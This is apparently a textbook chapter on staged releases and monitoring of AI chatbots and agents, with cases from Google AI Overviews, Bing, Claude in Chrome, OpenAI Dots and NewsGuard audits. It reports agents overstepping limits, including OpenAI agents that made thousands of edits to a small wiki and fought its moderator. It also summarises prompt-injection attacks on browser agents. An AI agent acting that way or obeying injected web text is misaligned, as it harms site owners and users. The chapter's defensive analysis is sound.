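Replaying old conversations leaves out whatever users and websites will do next. A developer can partly make up for this by running the new system on current requests and the live web while few or no people depend on its answers.

### Shadow running, previews and percentage rollouts

In shadow running, the new system receives a copy of each real request and answers it, but users see only the old system's answer. The questions and retrieved pages are real, and mistakes can't mislead users. But users also can't complain about a bad answer or republish it, so the developer needs graders to find the failures. Agents are harder to test this way. If the old agent books a bicycle space on the Skerra ferry, the new one must stop before booking a second, so its later steps go untested.

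A limited preview gives the new system to people who apply or people the developer chooses. They react to its answers and post screenshots. They are rarely typical users, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and some enjoy trying to break the product.

A percentage rollout gives the system to a random share of users, such as 1% and then 10%. The developer can compare the failure rate for these users with the rate for everyone else on the same day. Both groups depend on the same web, so a clear difference probably comes from the new system and not from a change in the news.

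| Method | Who sees the answers | Effect on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Limited preview | Volunteers or chosen users | Small, unless the product attracts attention |
| Percentage rollout | A random share of all users | Grows with the share |

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose each use fails independently with probability p. As in the rule of three, n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

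P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

Take a chatbot that would answer 10 million requests a day at full release and fails once in 500,000.

| Share of users | Requests per day | Chance of a failure on day one | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 18% | 15 days |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 86% | 36 hours |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | 3.6 hours |

The three times in the last column all correspond to 1.5 million requests, so a small stage delays the first failure but doesn't prevent it. It does reduce the number of failures that follow before the developer responds. If the developer needs two days to notice the problem and withdraw the system, users will meet another 40 failures on average at full release, compared with 0.4 at the 1% stage.

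Someone also has to notice the failure. If the developer hears about only one failure in 100, the chance of learning about any on the first day of the 1% stage falls from 18% to 0.2%. False answers about obscure facts are especially likely to go unreported. For example, a traveller who believes a wrong ferry rule has no reason to complain until they reach the quay.

### Failures that arrive with the audience

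The formula assumes that p is the same at every stage. This is reasonable for arithmetic mistakes, but the amount of bad content on the web can depend on how many people use the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people a month would ask a fully released chatbot what to take for knee pain. For $200 a month, a seller can maintain a page that gets a useless supplement into 10% of the answers. Each of those answers earns the seller 50 cents on average.

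| Share of users | Questions per month | Seller's income if the page exists | Does the page pay? | Bad answers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | $10 | No | 0 |
| 10% | 2,000 | $100 | No | 0 |
| 100% | 20,000 | $1,000 | Yes | 2,000 |

The 1% and 10% stages show no failures. By the rule of three, 2,000 questions without a failure suggest a failure rate below 0.15%, or at most 30 bad answers a month at full release, but the actual number is 2,000 a month. The developer's measurement was correct for the web as it was during testing, when nobody had a reason to publish the page. The seller breaks even only when the release reaches 20% of users, so any stage smaller than that would also have shown no failures.

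Even in its smallest release stage, a new chatbot will encounter web pages written for its competitors. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such pages show that attackers already expect to profit from agents, but they don't show how many more pages will appear when a particular product becomes popular.

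Feedback loops can also have a threshold. In the earlier model of the Skerra permit, each weekly question added 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 to the republication rate, and the removal rate was 0.2, so the claim spreads only if people ask more than 100 questions a week. In summer they ask 150. If the developer released the chatbot to half of these people, the chatbot would receive 75 questions a week and the claim would die out. The claim would spread only after the full release.

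A small release can still attract wide attention if the product is new enough. While Bing's chatbot was in limited preview, Simon Willison collected its strangest replies in a post. He wrote in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that the post had had over a million visitors by 24 February 2023. The preview also lasted long enough for Bing to find Marvin von Hagen's posts about it. Previews can therefore reveal some failures that depend on publicity, but an unpublicized rollout to a percentage of users probably won't.

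### Google's AI Overviews

Google tested its AI Overviews for a year before releasing them, starting in May 2023 with a trial called the Search Generative Experience. People could opt in through Search Labs, Google's programme for experimental features, and broader testing began in March 2024, according to Tech Edition's *Google unveils AI overviews in the US*. Google said it had served billions of queries with generative AI, Search Engine Land reported.

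On 14 May 2024, Google began releasing the feature to everyone in the United States. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Is Expanding A.I. Feature Availability in Search*, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that hundreds of millions of people would have access that week and that Google expected to reach over a billion by the end of the year.

The released version appeared less often than the trial version. Early in the trial, almost any search produced a generated answer, according to 9to5Google (2024). Search Engine Roundtable (2024) cited a study in which the share of searches with an Overview fell from 65% to 35%, although Google refused to give its own figure.

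Even so, people were soon sharing bizarre answers. One recommended eating one to three rocks a day. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reproduced it and traced it to the satirical newspaper The Onion. Another answer, based on the old Reddit joke, suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce so the cheese would stay on.

About two weeks after the release, Google explained that it had tested the feature before launch with deliberate attacks, samples of typical queries and a share of search traffic. But it said there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", and many of their searches were new. Some were nonsensical and seemed designed to produce errors. Google also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy.

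Google described the rocks question as a data void. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any page treated the question seriously. But a geological software company had republished the satirical article on its website, and the Overview repeated and linked to it.

The set of questions and the number of people looking for mistakes changed after release, but neither the rocks article nor the glue joke was new. In the notation used earlier, Q_t changed, not R_t. Google's explanation works well for the rocks, but less well for the glue. As Platformer pointed out, how to get cheese to stick to pizza is an ordinary question. It very probably came up among the billions of queries in the trial. Either the trial version answered it differently, or it gave a strange answer and nobody reported it. A tester could have looked for this weakness by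 adding forum jokes to the search results.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, included less satire, and limited the use of forum posts that might give misleading advice. It also restricted Overviews for queries where they had not helped, and added protections for health questions. These changes apply to whole classes of queries, so they can also prevent failures that nobody has reported yet.

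Google also reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an Overview. This figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it wouldn't include a wrong but harmless answer, such as a false ferry rule.

In June, a Google Overview recommended adding glue to pizza again. Google had stopped showing Overviews for the searches that had produced the original advice, but a developer tried "how much glue to add to pizza" and got a new one. 9to5Google reported that this answer relied on news articles about the original mistake. Google soon disabled this Overview too. Even a trial in which every mistake was reported could not have included this failure, because the release itself led to both the question and the sources. Before the scandal, hardly anyone would have searched for a quantity of glue, and the articles didn't exist.

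The product has since expanded again. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* summarises a 2026 podcast interview in which Reid said that Google shows an Overview only when it expects one to be useful, and that better models now let it cover more cases. The interview includes no accuracy figures. Satire still sometimes gets through, as in the boxing answer that Grossman and colleagues recorded in 2026. One case can't show how common such errors are, but this one combines a data void with a joke, like the rocks answer two years earlier.

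### What Microsoft learned from Bing's first week

Microsoft (2023) launched its new Bing on 7 February as a limited preview with a waiting list, and planned to admit millions of people within weeks. Its first report, *The new Bing & Edge*, covers seven days of use in more than 169 countries. Users gave a thumbs up to 71% of the answers they rated. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, because people can like a wrong answer if they don't know it is wrong.

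Some of the lessons concerned live information. Bing struggled with questions that needed very recent data, such as live sports scores. For questions with a direct factual answer, such as figures from financial reports, Microsoft planned to send the model four times as much retrieved material. Testers could have found both weaknesses without involving the public, by asking about the day's matches or a company's latest results.

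Microsoft learned from the preview that some users chatted for two hours and others used Bing for entertainment, which the company had not fully envisioned. Long chats could derail Bing. A laboratory test could have shown this, but not how many people would chat for so long.

Microsoft concluded that this kind of product development "can't be done solely in the lab". In its report, Microsoft attributed the odd replies to long sessions and the model's tendency to copy the user's tone, but did not mention that Bing could find posts about its own behaviour. A developer can therefore see a failure in a week of feedback without finding its cause.

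The preview was also large, with more than 45 million chats in the first month or so, according to Mehdi in *The New Bing and Edge*. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 45 million independent chats would probably have a rate below one in 15 million, provided that someone checked every chat and the web stayed the same.

### Agents that act on the live web

A browser agent can do more damage than a chatbot, so developers have released such agents more cautiously. Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan (*Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*). Users could choose which sites the agent could visit, and the agent asked for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic also blocked some categories of websites.

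In Anthropic's own tests, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. On a separate set of browser-specific attacks, the success rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection.

Anthropic opened the extension as a beta to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to every paid plan in December. The general release followed in 2026. Anthropic published new test results in November and again with the general release. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

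| Test | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Professional attackers, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (best available in November 2025) |
| Professional attackers, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which also gives a rate of 0.3% for Fable 5 with safeguards. No attack in the original test from the pilot succeeded against the newest models, even without safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test.

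Opus 4.5 with its November safeguards let through 1.4% of attacks in one test and 16.7% in a later one, about twelve times the rate. The two tests also differed in their settings and scoring, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole gap. But the later figure shows that a low rate against one set of attacks is a poor guide to the rate against another. Anthropic had warned in November that a 1% rate was still a meaningful risk.

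All these figures measure the conditional failure rate, not how often subscribers met an attack while browsing. The staged release did help in another way, because Anthropic monitors real use and adds the attacks it finds to the library it trains Claude on.

Anthropic also gave the agent more freedom as the audience grew. In the general release, the agent can act without asking for approval each time, and a classifier checks whether each action matches the user's request. The pilot's safety record would therefore have been incomplete evidence of the general release's safety, even against the same attacks.

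Outside researchers have kept finding security flaws in released agents. In July 2026, four teams broke AI agents within ten days, with Claude for Chrome among the targets (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). In November, researchers found that a single malicious web page could give an attacker access to a user's private chats with Muse, Meta's assistant (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*).

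OpenAI also released its Dots in stages. Each of these agents has its own cloud computer and can keep working after the user closes the app, for example by watching apartment listings. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 for personal subscribers to its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. It tested them with some subscribers to the $20 Plus plan in November and opened them to the rest on 2 December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

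In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained this schedule by saying that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. Safety was not the main reason OpenAI gave. Users in Europe had to wait longer for regulatory approvals. OpenAI told reporters that Pro users, whom it called "eager early adopters", had helped it make Dots more reliable. Plus subscribers may be less careful about what they connect to an agent and slower to notice a mistake.

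The product also changed between stages. In November, OpenAI began sending some tasks to cheaper models instead of GPT-6 Astra, and then released two newer models, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The December expansion also let Dots sign in to websites with saved passwords and, for Plus users in the United States, complete purchases. The two months of experience with Pro users therefore came partly from other models, and from Dots that had fewer permissions. Some protections don't depend on this experience, because the user must approve every purchase and can stop or redirect a task while it is running.

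### Users as test subjects

The case for releasing in stages is that it limits harm and makes a bad system easier to withdraw. OpenAI adds, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, that assessments both before and after deployment help it better understand hazards as they emerge in real conditions.

Releasing in stages makes the first users test subjects, and some of them are harmed. Asking for volunteers partly addresses this. People joined a waiting list for Bing and opted in to Google's trial, and they could reasonably expect mistakes. Google did not give that choice to the hundreds of millions of Americans who received AI Overviews in May 2024. Platformer argued that Google could have started with a few narrow categories of searches instead.

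Volunteers can't consent on behalf of other people, though. Townsend (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and fought its moderator's attempts to remove them. Limiting a release to 1% of users doesn't limit how much damage one agent can do to a website.

Skipping the stages would not solve this problem, because everyone would then be a test subject at once. The objection is strongest when a stage reveals something the developer could have found without users. It was hard to know in advance that people would chat with Bing for two hours, but much easier to check whether a search product could recognise a joke. A developer has a good argument for exposing users to uncertainty that is hard to resolve before release, but not to uncertainty that its own testing could have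 resolved.

### What a stopping rule should contain

A stopping rule sets out, before a stage begins, what would make the developer expand, pause or withdraw the release. Suppose the Skerra operator is about to release its booking agent to 1% of travellers.

The rule should first define what counts as a failure and how serious each kind is. A payment without the traveller's approval might end the stage at once, while false statements about luggage might count towards a limit. The rule should also state who checks the agent's work, since a stage will always appear free of failures if nobody looks for them.

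For the less serious failures, the rule must state how many checked uses are needed. If the operator wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 uses with no failures, about 474,000 with one, or 630,000 with two. It must choose one of these plans in advance, because extending the stage after each failure gives it several chances to pass by luck. Trying all three plans in turn would raise the chance of approving an agent that fails at exactly 1 in 100,000 from 5% to about 9%.

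A minimum duration for each stage also matters. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT took several days to pick up new posts, but a popular agent could reach 300,000 uses within hours, before any page published in response to the release had appeared in its answers.

The rule should specify who has the authority to withdraw the agent and how quickly they must do so. Withdrawal must also stop tasks already under way, because an agent that works in the background can keep making bookings after the operator has closed the app to new users. Any change to the model, its tools or its permissions should restart the count.

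Seeing no failures at one stage should never be enough to justify expanding to the next, because it can't show what attackers will do once the audience is worth their effort. Before each expansion, the operator should test the current version against planted pages and prompt injections, using stronger attacks than last time. It should also estimate how many failures would follow if the exposure rate rose tenfold or a hundredfold. If the operator couldn't accept that many failures, or couldn't withdraw the agent fast enough to prevent them, the agent should stay at its current stage.

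## Monitoring after release

Once a product has reached all its users, the developer can no longer limit who encounters its failures. The developer can still measure the product's behaviour every day, and repair or withdraw the product when failures become more common. The developer can also measure the exposure rate in real use, which no test before release could do.

### The parts of a working monitor

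To measure how often the chatbot in the Skerra examples gets current facts wrong, the company behind it could start with a fixed panel of 200 questions, asked every day. Because the questions stay the same, a jump in failures can't come from harder questions. If the panel included the question about electric bicycles, it would reveal the chatbot's mistake soon after the ferry's ban, as long as someone had updated the reference answer.

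The company also needs new questions about current events. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes the 14-day test in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day, researchers generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six regional services and put them to six chatbots. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from chatbots finding no sufficiently relevant page, and 32.7% from relying on a page about a related but different fact. Chatbots that retrieved the right source almost always answered correctly. A monitor that recorded only whether answers were right or wrong would not have shown why the answers were wrong, and the company might have tried to fix how the model reads pages instead of how it searches for them.

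Testing a model only on well-formed questions overstates its reliability. When the researchers added one false detail to each question about US and Canadian news, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19.0% and Grok 4's to 70.0%. Some of the monitoring questions should therefore contain the kinds of mistakes users make.

The company has to check a sample of real conversations to learn what users ask. A random sample can easily miss a false claim that few users ask about. If 500 of 10 million daily requests concern an invented claim, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 39% chance of including any of them. As with replayed conversations, the company can oversample riskier cases, such as answers that rest on a single site or on a page less than a week old.

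For each answer, the monitor should store the model version, the search queries, and the full text of the retrieved pages and tool results. A link is not enough because the page may change before anyone checks it. If a page turns out to be false, the company can search the stored text for every other answer that drew on it. It can also use these records to tell whether failures rose because bad pages turned up for more requests or because the model handled those pages worse.

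### A change in the model or a change in the web

Companies update their models while the web is changing, so a rise in failures may come from the update, the changes to the web, or both. Suppose a chatbot failed on 2% of questions in March and, after an update, on 5% in April. The company can separate the two causes by running both the old and new versions of the model on snapshots of the web from both months.

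| | March snapshot | April snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| New model | 2.5% | 5.0% |

Let F(m, w) be the failure rate of model m on snapshot w, with 1 for old and 2 for new. The total change splits into three parts:

F(2, 2) − F(1, 1) = [F(2, 1) − F(1, 1)] + [F(1, 2) − F(1, 1)] + I

The first bracket is the effect of the new model on the old web, 0.5 points. The second is the effect of the new web on the old model, 1.5 points. The remainder, I, is the 1.0 point that appears only when the new model runs on the new web. It could arise if the new model relies more readily on lone pages and April's web has more of them. Going back to the old model would lower the failure rate to 3.5%, which is still above the original 2%.

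The comparison is harder to run than it appears from the table. The two models will write different search queries, so each snapshot needs a search index with far more pages than either model retrieved in live use. The company could instead give both models the same documents, but the comparison would then leave out how they search. Graders must also judge each answer by the facts as they stood on the snapshot's date.

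With 200 independent questions in each run, the estimate of I is also uncertain by about five points either way, which would hide an effect of one point. Using 10,000 questions reduces the uncertainty to about 0.7 points.

### How long a change takes to detect

On an ordinary day, a chatbot that fails on 2% of 200 questions will produce about four failures, but two or seven would be unremarkable. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excess so that several slightly bad days count together. If X_t is the number of failures on day t, then

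S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + X_t − 6.5)

The company investigates when S reaches 8. The value 6.5 is close to the daily count that failure rates of 2% and 5% would explain equally well:

k = 200 · ln(0.98 / 0.95) / ln[(0.05 · 0.98) / (0.02 · 0.95)] ≈ 6.56

At a rate of 2%, the sum keeps returning to zero because the average count of 4 is well below 6.5. At 5%, the average count is 10, so the sum grows by about 3.5 a day. In this example, the rate rises on Thursday.

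| Day | Failures | S |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 0.5 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 0 |
| Thursday | 9 | 2.5 |
| Friday | 11 | 7.0 |
| Saturday | 10 | 10.5 |

Starting from zero, the test detects such a rise in about three days on average, and within three days in 71% of cases. False alarms would be at least 1,700 days apart on average if the questions fail independently and the normal failure rate is 2%.

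That second condition is doubtful, because OpenAI's replay study found that misbehaviour rates can vary a good deal from week to week within one deployment. If the failure rate sometimes settled at 3% for harmless reasons, the test would raise an alarm roughly every five or six weeks. The company would have to raise the threshold and accept a longer delay.

Audits at longer intervals detect the rise much later. The next table assumes that the rise begins at a random time between audits, that each audit is large enough to detect it, and that it affects 10 million requests a day.

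| Check | Average delay | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|
| Daily CUSUM | 3 days | 0.9 million |
| Monthly audit | 15 days | 4.5 million |
| Quarterly audit | 45 days | 13.5 million |

Planted posts have taken from about an hour to a week to appear in chatbots' answers. Even the daily test may therefore flag a false claim days after users have started reading it. A quarterly audit could miss the claim entirely if public interest in it lasted only two weeks.

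The daily test also detects only a broad deterioration. Suppose a false page makes the chatbot fail every day on one panel question that it used to answer correctly. The average count rises from about 4 to 5, still below 6.5, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. A separate record for each question would show the change. But neither separate records nor more frequent testing would help with a newly invented claim if the panel has no question about it. To catch it, someone has to notice the claim and write a question, or the sample of real conversations has to include it.

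### What practitioners find difficult

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected practitioners' views on monitoring in its report AI 800-4. For this work, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
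- **Operations:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of its outputs.
- **Security:** where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** wide effects on people and society.

Failures that come from live information fall into several categories. A lapsed ferry rule is a functionality problem, a blocked website is an operations problem, and a planted instruction is a security problem. If a different team monitors each category, none of them may notice that the same group of pages is causing all three problems.

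Workshop participants and the reviewed papers describe drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance, as hard to detect. One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and repairs would affect the measurement of drift. If engineers individually repair every failure on a fixed panel of questions, results on the panel will improve even when answers to other questions have not.

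Another barrier is that logs are often split between companies. A search company may hold the ranking, the AI company the prompt and answer, and a tool provider the booking result. Reconstructing one mistake then requires all three sets of records, with matching times. Rao and colleagues report that gathering logs is difficult even across a single distributed system.

They also found too little research on feedback between people and AI, by which they mean more than answers that return through search. For example, as users get used to a product, they may change how they ask questions or stop checking answers. The same error rate could then cause different amounts of harm a year apart.

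The NIST report records what practitioners say they lack and does not test monitoring methods. It leaves open how often to monitor, which one participant raised by asking, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

### NewsGuard's audits since 2024

Outsiders can monitor chatbots too, though they see only the answers and any links that come with them. NewsGuard has tested leading chatbots on false claims from the news since July 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. Each audit uses ten claims and the same three styles of prompt as the Pravda audit, so each chatbot receives 30 prompts.

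NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The table adds the first audit, as reported in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and two from the summer of 2025, from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes prompts that chatbots declined to answer.

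| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Refuted it | Repeated it, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The near-doubling from 18% to 35% is correct for those two months but summarizes the series poorly. Between the two Augusts, the share of false claims that chatbots refuted also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) notes that if refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Which measure matters more depends on the user. A careful reader will look elsewhere after a refusal but may stop searching after a false answer.

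The figures also jump from month to month. The rate of repeated claims rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as the 17-point rise between the two Augusts. Each audit tests only ten claims, so a few difficult ones can change the result considerably.

NewsGuard attributes the higher rate to web search, which exposed chatbots to unreliable pages and led them to answer questions they had once declined by citing their knowledge cutoff. The disappearance of refusals fits this explanation. But the models, the web and the claims all changed between audits. An outside auditor can't run last year's chatbot on this year's web, so the audits can't show how much each change contributed to the higher rate.

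NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate, so January's figure is the latest published.

NewsGuard's audits test claims in the month they are spreading, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. Changing the claims each time makes the audits harder to compare, but it can reveal failures that a fixed set of questions misses. Monitoring needs both fixed and changing questions, and the results should be reported separately.

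### The test by NPR and NewsGuard

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a more favourable result from a test that NewsGuard ran with the American broadcaster in mid-July 2026. The test used 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The six chatbots refuted the false story about three quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

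This result is closer to NewsGuard's January result than it sounds from the headlines, although it sounds much better. If chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of answers, they refuted them in at most about 72%. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the methods differ in several ways.

| | NewsGuard, January 2026 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 false claims in the news | 15 stories that foreign states or their allies spread |
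| Age of claims | Usually spreading that month | Up to about seven months |
| Prompts | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral and leading |
| Products | 11 chatbots | The six most used US chatbots |
| Main figure | Share that repeated the claim | Share that refuted it |

A test should be easier if it leaves out malicious prompts and uses older stories, which fact-checkers have had time to address. But NPR counted an answer as refuting a story only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer from Meta AI failed because it presented a fabricated report as real and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

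NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, and the chatbots did better. For this comparison, an AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the story uncritically. A page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass, although a user might open only the false ones. This rule favors search engines, so the chatbots' advantage is probably real for questions of this kind. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and their results varied widely between companies.

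Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. This is a fair objection to treating the result as an overall error rate, but data voids occur with rare questions. The companies' repairs are a bigger problem for repeating the test. Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared, and Google said it had updated some responses. A second run of the same questions would show an improvement even if the products handled new false stories no better.

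### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must have a written plan for this monitoring. Article 73 also requires them to report serious incidents.

Article 15 covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

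These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for decisions about jobs, education, credit and law enforcement, but not an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about ferries. The rule on feedback loops is narrower still, because it covers only systems that "continue to learn". A chatbot with fixed weights does not obviously do that, yet a permit rule it invented can come back to it through a search. A recruitment system with fixed weights that searches the web could have the same problem and, on a plain reading, be subject to the monitoring duty but not the feedback rule.

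The dates have also moved. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, which covers Article 72. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, including Article 15, start later, so the monitoring duty will have little practical effect before then. Cooley, a law firm, summarises the new timetable:

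- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

The amendment also gives some medium-sized companies more flexibility in how they monitor. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must track and report serious incidents, but a false ferry rule would be very unlikely to count as one.

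### Private data, late facts and harm before an alarm

Monitoring depends on records that can expose users' private information. A stored prompt may describe an illness, and a retrieved document may be someone's private email. Rao and colleagues cite work on a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in which protecting users means keeping less detail. A company could store public web pages in full, keep only a category and a verdict for private documents, and delete raw prompts after a few weeks. This would protect users fairly well, but investigators could not reconstruct an old failure that began in a private document. Sharing full records with outside auditors may also be illegal without users' consent.

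The right answer may not be available at the time of monitoring. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying into Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au, both of which NewsGuard rates as generally reliable, repeated the story. Talbot and Olson report that six days after the claim appeared, six of 11 chatbots stated it as fact. NewsGuard had to check the flight histories and contact the tracking company to establish that the claim was false.

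An automated grader with web access would probably have found the same articles and marked the false answers as correct. Graders therefore need evidence from a source the chatbot did not use, such as a telephone call to the ferry operator. Gathering it adds to the delay. If facts take four days to confirm, a CUSUM test that needs three days of results will raise its alarm after about a week. The company should also regrade stored answers when the facts become clear. Otherwise, its records will show a low failure rate for the days when most sources were wrong.

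A model can also keep giving a false answer after the error has been found. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims and fake content, and received misinformation both before and after it published articles on that material. A company that finds a false answer should therefore keep asking the question until the answer changes.

A three-day delay may be acceptable for a wrong answer about luggage. But an agent that spends money or deletes files can do lasting damage in its first minute, long before any alarm. For those actions, the developer has to rely on safeguards such as requiring the traveller to approve each Skerra payment.
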